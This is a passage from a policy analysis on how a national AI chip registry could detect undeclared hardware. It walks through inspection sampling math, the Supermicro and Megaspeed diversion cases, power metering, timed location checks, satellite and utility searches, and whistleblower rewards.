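The regulator has the serial numbers of all 2,001 chips and can ask about each one. If the owner says it sold them, there should be a buyer. If it says it scrapped them, there should be a certificate. If it says they never arrived, the regulator can ask the distributor for a signed delivery note. The detection probability here could be close to 100 percent, far above the 36 percent that made honesty cheaper in the first example of the owner's calculation. But the regulator has to compare the declaration with the sellers' records, and follow up if the owner ignores its letter.

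Now suppose the owner had bought the 2,001 chips through three front companies, 667 chips each. None would reach the reporting threshold of 1,000, so none would have to file. The sellers' reports would still list all three purchases, but to connect them to the owner, the regulator would have to notice that they were paid for from the same bank account or delivered to the same warehouse in Dayton. Sellers should therefore report the payer and the delivery address as well as the buyer's name, and should include sales too small to require a declaration from the buyer.

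The owner might instead have bought the chips second-hand from a start-up that closed before the registry began. The server maker's records would show that the start-up received 2,001 chips, but nobody would be left to say where they went. The chips would be counted among the 60,000 in the national balance, with nothing to link them to the owner. The sellers' records for Example Compute and Example Research would add up to 9,999, the same as the declaration, so the computer would report a match.

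## Inspecting declared sites

The invented owner has passed the paper check, but the regulator can still send inspectors. Visiting a declared site is a good way to catch an owner who lists chips it doesn't have. It will catch an owner who hides chips only if the chips are in the building and the inspectors look for chips that aren't on the list.

A sensible inspection would go in this order:

1. Choose the site. Some visits should follow up a suspicion, such as a mismatch in the sales records, but the regulator should pick others at random so that no owner can count on escaping a visit.
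2. Draw a random sample of serial numbers from the register.
3. Find each chip in the sample and confirm its identity.
4. Count all the AI hardware in the hall, whether or not it is on the list.
5. Compare the site's power use with the hardware the owner declared.
6. Ask the owner to explain any differences, and check the explanations.

The owner should confirm its list just before the inspectors draw the sample. Otherwise, it could claim that any missing chips were sold recently. The inspectors should show the owner the sample only when they arrive. If an owner has several sites, inspectors should visit them all at the same time. Columbus and Dayton, for example, are about 70 miles apart, so a truck could move the same servers from one to the other between visits on different days.

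### How many chips to check

Let d be the share of listed chips that are absent, and n the number of chips the inspector checks. Each random check has a probability of 1 − d of landing on a chip that is there. The probability that all n checks do so is (1 − d)^n, so the chance of finding at least one absent chip is:

1 − (1 − d)^n

If 5 percent of the declared chips are absent, an inspector who checks 59 at random has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95^59) of finding at least one missing. If only 1 percent are absent, the inspector needs about 300 checks for the same chance.

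The formula applies when an inspector always notices a missing chip. If the owner has put a replica in place of each missing chip, and the inspector recognizes replicas only half the time, each check is half as likely to reveal a missing chip, so d/2 replaces d in the formula.

| Share of listed chips absent | Absent chips on a list of 9,999 | Checks needed for 95% detection | Checks needed if the inspector misses half the replicas |
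|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 1,000 | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | about 500 | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | about 100 | 299 | 598 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the list, as long as the list is much longer than the sample. An owner of 100,000 chips needs no more checks than an owner of 10,000, so inspectors can check a smaller share of the chips at large sites. On short lists, the formula gives slightly more checks than necessary. With 10 chips absent from a list of 1,000, about 260 checks are enough.

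The inspector also has to spread the checks across many servers. H100s usually come eight to a server, and an owner who lacks one chip in a server probably lacks the other seven. Checking all 64 chips in eight servers is therefore little better than checking one chip in each, which would find a 5 percent shortfall only about a third of the time. Choosing chips individually from the whole list avoids this problem, but the inspector has to visit more servers.

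If all 59 sampled chips are present, as many as 500 of the 9,999 could still plausibly be missing. If one is absent, the true share missing could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 9 percent, and a technician may have sent that chip away for repair and forgotten to file the form. The inspector should therefore draw a larger sample before accusing anyone.

Everything on the hypothetical owner's list exists, so d is zero, and the formula gives a detection probability of zero for any number of checks. This owner would pass because sampling the register tests only whether its entries are correct.

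### Counting from the floor

To test whether the list is complete, the inspector has to start with the hardware. Suppose the 2,001 undeclared chips are running in the owner's building in Columbus, alongside 6,399 declared ones. At eight chips to a server, the declared chips would fill 800 servers, but the hall contains 1,050, which two people could count in a morning.

They could also pick servers at random from the racks and look up their serial numbers in the register. About 24 percent of the servers in the hall would be missing from it, so a dozen picks would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one unregistered server.

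Inspectors need access to locked rooms, storage areas and the loading bay, since chips still in their boxes count too. In a shared building, such as the one in Dayton where Example Research rents space, they also need to know whose equipment is in the next cage. The owner may say that the extra servers belong to another company. In that case, the servers should appear in both the building operator's notice and that company's declaration. If they appear in neither, the inspectors have found a discrepancy.

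### Labels and the Supermicro case

An inspector who reads a serial number off a sticker confirms only where the sticker is, not that the declared hardware is there. A recent American criminal case suggests that this check can be very weak evidence.

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send restricted AI servers to China. One was Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and pretended to be their final user, and that a logistics firm repackaged them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

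According to the indictment, the defendants prepared for the manufacturer's August 2025 audit of its customer by setting out thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers were supposed to be. Some of the replicas were allegedly used again for a Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, and a broker allegedly put serial-number stickers on the replicas and their boxes while surveillance cameras recorded them.

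Sun has since pleaded guilty under an agreement with prosecutors and is due to be sentenced on September 8, 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). The third man, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro. Sun's plea makes the account more credible, but it does not prove the charges against Liaw and Chang.

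If the allegations are right, a bigger sample would not have helped. In a warehouse full of replicas, one good check would expose the fraud, but reading stickers would not, no matter how many the inspector read. Inspectors should therefore consider how good each check is before deciding how many to make.

A regulator should also be wary of leaving the checking to sellers, because a seller's audit is not independent if one of its employees is helping the buyer. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that Taiwanese prosecutors have charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, over exports of AI servers to China. The charges are only allegations.

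Serial numbers are still worth recording, because investigators who find a server can use its number to trace the first buyer. In November 2026, after reports that servers with banned Nvidia chips had turned up in Shanghai, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte traced them by serial number and said it had shipped them to a buyer in Malaysia near the end of 2025 (AsiaOne, *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer*, 2026). But a serial number on a box in a warehouse is weak evidence that the server is inside.

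### Making a chip prove its identity

Scher and Thiergart suggest a stronger check that uses secret keys. The manufacturer puts a different secret key in each chip and gives the registry a matching public key, which can be used to verify the chip's digital signatures but not to produce them. The inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with the secret key. The computer then checks the signature against the public key for that serial number. Because the number is new each time, a recording of an old signature will not pass.

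A replica with no working processor would fail immediately. But a correct signature shows only that whatever answered had access to the right key. The key might be in a chip at the other end of a network cable, or someone might have copied it.

The inspector can therefore also test the chip by running a calculation on it. A calculation of 6 × 10^16 operations takes an H100 about a minute at its full dense 16-bit speed, and a chip with a fifth of that speed would need five minutes. If the calculation also has to fill most of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, a chip with less memory cannot do it in the same way. The inspector chooses the inputs on the day, so the owner can't prepare the answers.

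Both checks are much stronger if the inspector first disconnects the servers from outside networks and tests the whole sample at once. Otherwise, a few real chips might produce the results for many missing ones. Inspectors should run the test with their own software and open a handful of servers to confirm that the machine producing the results is the one in front of them.

The cost is modest. At the rental price of $2 an hour from the earlier example, ten minutes on 59 chips costs about $20. If those chips are part of a training run on 8,000, the whole run may have to stop, which would raise the cost to about $2,700. The inspectors could reduce the disruption by waiting until the run has saved its progress. Owners may worry more about secrecy, since they would be letting a government run software on machines that hold customers' data. Letting owners clear the servers before the test would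 ease some of that worry, provided the inspectors have already chosen which ones to test.

### The Megaspeed count

The dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, illustrates what can happen when nobody has checked a buyer's deliveries against the hardware in its data halls. A letter from senior Democrats to Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which the Senate Finance Committee (2026) released on December 2, puts Megaspeed's purchases at nearly $12 billion between March 2024 and June 2025. But customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia list at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing 136,000 chips, from the company's launch in 2023 to November 2025, according to Crypto News Navigator.

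The customs figures imply a price of about $34,000 per chip, so $12 billion would buy roughly 355,000 chips. The two totals could both be right, because they cover different periods and the customs records cover only two countries. But they differ by more than 200,000 chips, many times the invented owner's holding.

Nvidia's staff visited some of Megaspeed's data centers. Crypto News Navigator reports that they saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips, although more than half of the hardware Megaspeed had imported was from that generation, which is newer than the H100. Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI suggests that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centers held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported.

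In Indonesia, police searched a Megaspeed subsidiary in 2026 at the FBI's request. According to an unnamed Indonesian official cited in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026), they found no AI chips, and server racks that nobody seemed to have unpacked. The official said investigators believed much of Megaspeed's hardware had gone on to China.

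On December 1, Nvidia's Jensen Huang spent 11 hours in a closed interview with two House committees. According to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, he did not recall or know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or what checks Nvidia had made on it. This is the background to Senator Warren's challenge to him over whether he had counted all the chips.

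Huang disputes the main accusation, saying in a prepared statement that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge" (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Huang conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. That concession concerns chip smuggling in general and does not identify Megaspeed as the source.

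Nvidia also says that it voluntarily stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed still imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after that, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both could be true, because Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through other companies, and stopping its own sales might not stop every reseller.

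The senators' letter says the Justice Department has been criminally investigating Megaspeed. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found that, as of December 1, there were no public charges and neither the Justice Department nor the FBI had confirmed an investigation.

A gap between the number of chips imported and the number visitors saw does not prove diversion, because some chips may have been in storage, on their way to a site, or in buildings the visitors never entered. Seeing several thousand chips also does not prove that the rest are there. To establish whether any were missing, inspectors would have had to bring a list of every chip delivered and ask where each one was. A registry would have given them that list and the name of the person required to account for the chips.

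### What the power meter can add

AI chips use so much electricity that a large hidden cluster should noticeably raise a site's power use. At about 1.3 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the server and cooling, 9,999 chips draw up to 13 megawatts, and 12,000 draw up to 15.6 megawatts. If an owner declares 9,999 chips but its meters read 15 megawatts, it needs to explain at least 2 megawatts of extra demand.

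Few data centers run every chip at full load all the time. Assuming for simplicity that power falls in proportion to load, 12,000 chips at 80 percent load draw about 12.5 megawatts, which is within the limit for 9,999 chips.

| Chips in use | Load | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 9,999 | 100% | 13.0 MW |
| 12,000 | 100% | 15.6 MW |
| 12,000 | 80% | 12.5 MW |

A high reading is therefore more informative than a low one. The regulator should ask for the meter's readings at short intervals, such as every 15 minutes, and look at the peaks, because a monthly average could hide the few days when all 12,000 chips were busy. Even the peaks would never pass 13 megawatts if the owner always kept its load below about 83 percent.

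Metering each site separately makes undeclared chips easier to detect. If they are all in Columbus, the owner has declared 6,399 running chips there, which need about 8.3 megawatts, but the 8,400 chips actually there need up to 10.9 megawatts. The excess is then 31 percent of the expected power instead of 20 percent, and the owner would have to stay below 76 percent load to hide it.

To go further, the regulator needs to know how busy the chips were. Cloud companies bill customers by the hour, so the regulator can check their invoices against the number of chips they declared. In a 30-day month, 9,999 chips can supply at most 7.2 million chip-hours. If an owner that declared 9,999 chips billed customers for 8 million, it had more chips than it declared or rented some from someone else. An owner that uses the hardware itself has only its own logs, and it could leave the hidden chips out of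 those too.

The regulator also needs separate readings for cooling, which takes more power in summer, and a list of the other equipment on the meter. Ordinary servers and storage can easily draw a megawatt in a shared building. Without these details, the estimate may be off by as much as the 2.6 megawatts the regulator is trying to find.

Power figures are more useful when the suspected gap is large. Even at the H100's 1.3 kilowatts each, Megaspeed's 136,000 imported chips would have needed about 177 megawatts. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that the hardware Megaspeed imported did not match its declared data center capacity. A regulator could have made the same comparison before sending inspectors.

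A power check seems best for choosing which site to visit and for testing an owner's explanation afterwards. A reading of 12.5 megawatts would not be enough to establish whether the hypothetical owner told the truth.

### Timing a chip's replies

Inspectors visit only occasionally, and an owner can move chips the day after an inspection. Location verification can check where the chips are between visits. A trusted server at a known place sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server measures how long the answer takes.

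Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond. If the answer comes back after two milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometers away, because the signal had to travel both ways. A radio link could be faster, but the speed of light would still limit the distance to 300 kilometers. Each server that receives a reply can draw a circle on a map this way, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

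A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is close to the server, because nothing can make a chip seem nearer than it is, provided that its key is still inside it. But slow equipment, a roundabout route or a busy network can delay the reply from a nearby chip, so a slow reply proves very little.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report from the Georgetown research group CSET, compared ways to verify a chip's location. Feldgoise, one of its three authors, described the findings to Tavenner. The researchers assessed physical inspections, chips that owners mail in, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation on whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. All the other methods, including satellite positioning and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, fell short on security.

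The researchers compared costs in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. This is plausible, since the same servers can time many thousands of chips repeatedly, while inspectors have to travel. CSET still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads, and timed replies have serious limitations, according to the interview.

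Feldgoise expects location verification to help mainly by flagging chips outside their intended locations and by making smuggling more expensive. The added cost would deter some smuggling, but he says nobody can know exactly how much.

Location accuracy is a bigger obstacle for a domestic registry. CSET puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Columbus from Dayton, or Malaysia from China, but not a declared data center from an undeclared warehouse ten miles away.

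The method also works only for chips that send replies, which a chip can't do if it is in a box or its owner has disconnected it. A missing reply from a registered chip at least gives the regulator a reason to question the owner, but nobody would notice that an unregistered chip hadn't replied. CSET's cost comparison covers exported chips that may have crossed a border, so it doesn't show that timed replies would be better than inspections at finding an owner's undeclared hardware within the United States.

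Nvidia has already moved toward using the method. On November 30, 2026, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its data center chips must use its Fleet Intelligence tool to prove where the chips are, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date. The requirement would not apply to the invented owner, which is American, and the information would go first to Nvidia, which wants to keep selling to the companies it is checking.

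The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location verification for AI chips. It was still a proposal on October 30, 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The bill is meant to improve the enforcement of export controls, so it would be more useful for a registry of exported chips than for one that covers domestic owners.

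### Where a chip is and who owns it

Even perfect location data would not show who owns the chips. If a cloud company sells 3,000 chips to its neighbor and leaves them in the same racks, their replies take exactly as long as before. No timing measurement can detect the sale, though it may have moved one of the two companies across a threshold. To detect it, the regulator needs the matched reports from buyer and seller.

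The people who control an owner may be even harder to identify. The research group C4ADS (2026) describes a web of ultimate owners behind Megaspeed, some of whom may have ties to China. An inspector could confirm that all of a company's chips were in the declared building in Malaysia and still not know who controlled the company.

A chip's user can also be different from its owner. Crypto News Navigator reports that Megaspeed leases computing power at many of its sites to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. A chip can therefore be at its declared address and registered to the right owner while a customer in another country uses all of its computing power. To find out about customers, an inspector has to ask for contracts and payment records.

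### How many inspectors it would take

The staffing of American export enforcement gives some idea of scale. Gerut reports that the Trump administration asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal year 2027, which would double the export control workforce. Congress had already approved an extra $44 million, and there are plans for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. But these staff have to cover everything from machine tools to missile parts, and many will never inspect a data center.

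A national compute registry could manage with far fewer inspectors. Suppose it covers 300 owners with two sites each. At ten minutes a chip, a pair of inspectors needs about ten hours for 59 checks, so two pairs can finish in a day and spend a second day counting the hardware in the hall. If each of the four inspectors also spends three days on preparation and follow-up, a visit takes 20 working days of staff time. Visiting all 600 sites every year would take 12,000 working days, or about 55 full-time inspectors. Visiting one site in five each year would take 11 inspectors.

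Those numbers rise quickly if the regulator wants to find small shortfalls. With 299 checks, the sampling alone takes one pair of inspectors about 50 hours. Inspectors must also be able to tell a working server from a good imitation, and the data centers they inspect will be trying to hire the same people.

The inspectors would all go to the addresses in the declarations. If the hypothetical owner keeps its 2,001 chips in an undeclared warehouse in Dayton, even 55 inspectors would have no reason to visit it.

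## Searching for hardware that nobody declared

The owner didn't declare the warehouse in Dayton or the 2,001 chips inside it. Officials can search the register for duplicate serial numbers, impossible dates and totals that don't add up, but leaving a chip out causes none of these errors. To find undeclared chips, they need evidence from outside the register, such as an aerial photograph, an electricity bill or a tip from an electrician.

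### Estimating what a register leaves out

*Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (Kasmi, Saint-Drenan and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of checking a register from outside. It compares the French national grid operator's record of small rooftop solar systems with aerial photographs. A computer program found 589,623 systems in the photographs, with a combined capacity of 2.90 gigawatts.

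The program missed many real panels and mistook some other objects for panels. To measure these errors, the researchers reviewed a sample of its detections by hand and checked whether it had found systems they knew about from other sources. If a program reports 100 systems, 90 of them real, and it usually finds 60 percent of real systems, the true number is about 90 / 0.6, or 150.

After a correction of this kind, the estimate rose to 822,981 systems and 4.03 gigawatts. The grid operator had recorded 3.90 gigawatts, about 3 percent less. The researchers had also matched the dates, because a system installed after the photograph would otherwise look like an error.

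The national totals agreed partly because local errors canceled out. The record was too low in 25 areas, by 228 megawatts in all, and too high in eight, by 99 megawatts. In the worst area, southern Corsica, the record contained only 39 percent of the estimated capacity. A national balance of chips could likewise add up even if one region's records were badly incomplete.

Much of the missing capacity was due to smaller grid operators' reporting, not to owners failing to declare their panels. France has around 130 local grid operators, one of which serves about 95 percent of customers. Where a smaller operator was responsible, the record covered 42 percent less of the capacity than elsewhere in the same area. Under their most cautious assumptions, Kasmi and colleagues found 172 megawatts missing, and the smaller operators' reporting accounted for 77 of them. Nothing the researchers tested explained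 the other 95, and some owners may not have declared their panels.

The public version of the French register seemed less complete than the operator's own because, to protect privacy, it leaves out municipalities with fewer than ten systems. At first, 32 areas seemed to have capacity missing, but only eight did once the researchers allowed for this rule. If a government publishes a chip register without its smaller owners, outside auditors will need to know they were left out, or they will report declared hardware as undeclared.

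A chip regulator could make a similar estimate by counting sites. Suppose an independent search finds 50 sites with AI chips, and 40 of them are among the 400 on the register. The search has found one in ten registered sites. If it also found one in ten unregistered sites, the 10 it found imply that there are about 100 unregistered sites.

The search was probably worse at finding undeclared sites. Solar panels have to face the sky, and most of their owners have no reason to hide them, whereas an owner who leaves chips off a register will also try to keep them out of sight. If the search finds only one hidden site in fifty, the same 10 sites imply a total of 500. An estimate that ignores concealment is likely to be too low, and nobody can work out how much to correct it without already knowing about some hidden sites.

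### What satellites can see

Anyone can buy satellite images, and searching them does not require the owner's cooperation. Epoch AI orders new high-resolution pictures of data centers from commercial operators and uses free images from Google Earth and a European satellite. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes another effort outside government.

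Chips are indoors, so analysts look for the equipment that cools them. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how this equipment varies with the size of the site.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | How it looks from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual on a building of about 2,000 square meters |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Much like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
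| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | Fits in a 12-meter shipping container |

A site with 10,000 chips stands out because its building is small for the amount of cooling it needs. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of this size are mostly detectable if nobody is deliberately hiding them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect.

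Their evidence for the limit comes largely from a satellite-image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It correctly identified every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to establish how well it works on small data centers, because a classifier that detects half of such sites would still miss all four about one time in 16.

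The perfect score on large sites calls for caution too. In the solar audit, the program found 84 percent of real systems in benchmark tests but only 61 percent by the end of the full process. A classifier's success at finding real data centers also doesn't measure how often it raises false alarms. If a country had 100,000 buildings of a suitable size and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, officials would have to rule out 1,000 buildings.

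Analysts who rely on public sources may miss much larger sites, because they first have to know where to look. Epoch AI said some data centers are too obscure to appear in news, rumors or existing databases, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI expects to miss many sites below 100 megawatts, ten times the limit suggested by Clymer's results.

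The Dayton warehouse would need about 2.6 megawatts at the 1.3 kilowatts per chip used earlier, or about 2 megawatts at Koopmanschap and Barten's rounder figure. Both figures are within the range of sizes that the classifier missed, so satellite images alone would probably not reveal the warehouse.

A search method that works only above 10,000 H100-equivalents can miss owners who exceed a regulatory threshold of 10,000, because they need to hide only the excess. An owner with 19,000 H100s could declare 9,999 and keep the other 9,001 at an undeclared site, which would be below the method's limit. The undeclared chips might not need a separate building either. If the owner rented space for them in a large data center under another company's name, a satellite would show a data center that officials already knew about.

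Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, including from the side, but these pictures also show only the outside of a building. Flying over another country requires its permission.

### Electricity records

Chips that run day and night use a lot of electricity at a steady rate. Most commercial buildings use much less at night, so a utility's records can help officials find a data center that looks like an ordinary warehouse.

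Other businesses have steady demand for electricity too. A 10-megawatt data center could be mistaken for a paper mill, a chemical plant or a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. A 1-megawatt data center could be mistaken for a hotel, a cold-storage warehouse or a large supermarket. At 0.1 megawatts, millions of customers in the United States have similar demand.

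A national regulator could ask utilities for customers' names and addresses as well as the size of their loads, which would make electricity records more useful for finding small sites than these comparisons suggest. Suppose the utility in Dayton has 150 customers that use more than 1 megawatt, and 30 of them have nearly constant demand. Officials might recognize 25 of those as hospitals, factories and cold stores, and could then telephone or visit the other five. A regulator looking for sites of 100 chips would have far too many customers to check this way.

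An owner that generates its own power may not appear in the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that generating power on site could become less suspicious if governments encourage data centers to supply their own electricity. Fuel deliveries and environmental permits for generators could reveal some of these owners.

Electricity data and satellite images miss somewhat different sites. A warehouse that looks ordinary from above can still use far more electricity than a warehouse normally would. But both methods become less reliable as sites get smaller, so a regulator shouldn't treat them as fully independent.

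### Permits, company records and money

Building permits can reveal a data center before its owner installs any chips. They may describe the floor area, backup generators, cooling and electrical connection. Local governments often publish them, so journalists and researchers can use them as easily as regulators can.

The name on a permit may not reveal who owns the project. According to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, developers often keep a project under an obscure holding company for as long as possible, and Meta used one called Wildcat LLC. The reason is usually commercial, since a landowner might raise the price for a rich buyer. A regulator with access to records of ultimate owners could identify the company behind the project. Permits are less useful when an owner moves chips into a building that already has enough power and cooling, because there may be little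 new construction to approve.

Financial records have received less attention. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include financial intelligence, and they classify it as a way to stop people acquiring chips secretly rather than to find hidden sites. But 2,001 chips cost about $62 million, and a purchase of that size usually leaves records of payments, loans and insurance policies.

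Tax records may be especially good evidence because an owner who hides chips from the registry still has a reason to report them to the tax authority. A company that deducts the full $62 million from its taxable profits saves about $13 million at the US federal rate of 21 percent, and it would lose that saving if it also left the chips out of its tax accounts. The accounts would show the cost of equipment but not serial numbers, so an auditor would have to ask what the company had bought.

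Banks and tax offices hold this information in confidence, and a regulator would need legal authority to see it. Searching every company's accounts for unexplained equipment would be hard to justify, but it is more reasonable to ask for the accounts of an owner that has declared 9,999 chips and appears in an unexplained delivery record. Financial checks would still miss purchases through foreign companies or banks that don't cooperate.

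### People who know about the chips

A hidden cluster needs people to buy, install and maintain it. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) lists employees of exporters, server makers, distributors, resellers and data center operators as people who might notice illegal chip shipments. For the Dayton warehouse, the list would also include the landlord, the electrician and whoever prepared the false declaration.

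Suppose 20 people know about a warehouse of undeclared chips, and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. If only five people know, the chance falls to 23 percent. These figures assume that people decide independently, but one dismissal could frighten all of them into silence. Many may also be unaware that the chips are missing from the register. An electrician who connects a server hall, for example, has no reason to think its owner has broken the law.

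*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programs as relatively simple and ready to use, but says their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. The paper also suggests interviewing staff, since inconsistent accounts could expose a violation even if nobody comes forward.

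Some evidence suggests that insiders will report chip crimes. In early 2025, authorities in Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million. The arrests followed an anonymous tip, according to the *Issue Brief* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald works.

### Paying for information

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) offers a model for rewarding such tips. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. In one case, three people shared $83 million after exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, which had paid a $415 million settlement. Grunewald reports that the program had awarded more than $2.2 billion by June 2025. Research suggests the program has also reduced fraud, though few studies have looked at this.

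The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would create a similar program for violations of export controls. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). A House committee had sent its own version to the full House in April (Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) tracks its progress). The Senate's version was pending in the House on June 11, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). Like the Chip Security Act, the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

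Under the Senate's text, people of any nationality could report violations, anonymously if they wished, although the Commerce Department might ask for their identity before paying them. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. It would then have to update the whistleblower at least every 90 days. Rewards would come from fines the department had collected.

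An employer could not dismiss, demote or threaten an employee for reporting. An employee dismissed for reporting could sue for reinstatement, double the lost pay, interest and legal costs. These protections cover employment, so they seem to offer little to a self-employed electrician who loses a customer.

The bill also tries to discourage false reports. To receive a reward, a whistleblower must give the information under penalty of perjury, and the department can ban people who repeatedly file reports that aren't credible. Anyone who knowingly reports false information isn't protected against retaliation.

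Compliance and audit staff generally can't receive a reward for what they learn in that role unless they have reported the problem internally and waited 120 days. This rule doesn't apply if they have reason to believe that the company is obstructing an investigation or that reporting is necessary to prevent serious financial harm. The restriction encourages companies to correct their own mistakes. But it would matter a great deal in a compute registry, because the employee who compiles the declaration may know better than anyone that it is false, and 120 days is long enough to move 2,001 chips. A registry law could shorten the wait.

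The bill would not reward a tip about the Dayton warehouse, because an American company that hides chips in Ohio hasn't exported anything. The Treasury Department already pays for information about money laundering and sanctions violations, including some illegal exports, but its program wouldn't normally cover a false declaration, so a registry law would need its own. At the same rates, a whistleblower would receive $5 million to $15 million from the $50 million penalty in the earlier example.

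Such rewards depend on the government's ability to collect the fine. Grunewald considers this the most serious problem for export controls, because many smugglers are small foreign resellers with no American assets. Collecting fines would be easier under a domestic registry, because the owners it covers hold valuable hardware in the country.

### Tracking chips or looking for buildings

Scher and Thiergart advise governments to put most of their effort into tracking chips, because hidden sites are hard to find. Several small sites might train a model together, and a site with 5,000 H100s would use about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They doubt that this much power use would reveal the site. They also argue that inspectors who visit a suspicious data center will end up looking for AI chips, so officials might as well track the chips from the start. The narrow chip supply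 chain is also easier to watch than thousands of buildings.

The argument is persuasive for new chips. If the registry has followed every chip from the factory, officials can ask a chip's last registered owner where it is, and don't need to search rooftops for cooling towers. The argument is much weaker for old chips, because a tracking system that begins today can't recover a past sale that nobody recorded, such as the closed start-up's sale of the 2,001 chips.

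The search therefore matters most in a registry's first years. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if a government controlled all new chips, it would need to find hidden ones only once, when the system began. That seems right in principle, though theft and smuggling would keep adding a few more. The hidden chips would also make up a smaller share of total computing power as owners installed newer ones.

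Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centers, but say that focusing on data centers may be enough in less adversarial situations, such as domestic regulation. A national registry could rely mainly on chip records and reserve building searches for regions where many chips are missing or for owners whose records don't make sense.

### Combining several checks

Baker and colleagues propose verifying international agreements through six largely independent layers: security features inside chips, devices that monitor the data passing between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They expect that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance without the others. They treat satellite images as a less robust supplement.

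A regulator today would have weaker tools, but combining them would improve the chance of detection. Suppose electricity records, financial records and whistleblowers each have a 30 percent chance of exposing the Dayton warehouse. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, so the chance that at least one exposes it is about 66 percent.

Together, the checks find fewer sites if the same cause defeats several of them. Suppose half of all hidden sites belong to careful owners who defeat all three checks, while each check independently has a 60 percent chance of finding a site that belongs to a careless owner. Each check still finds 30 percent of all hidden sites on average. Together, the three find 94 percent of the careless owners' sites and none of the careful owners' sites, or 47 percent overall.

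| How the three checks fail | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Independently | 66% |
| Together for careful owners, independently for others | 47% |
| Always together | 30% |

In the first example of the owner's calculation, the owner did better by declaring honestly once the chance of detection passed 36 percent. Three independent checks would raise the chance well above that, but three checks that always failed together would not, because they would catch no more than one check alone.

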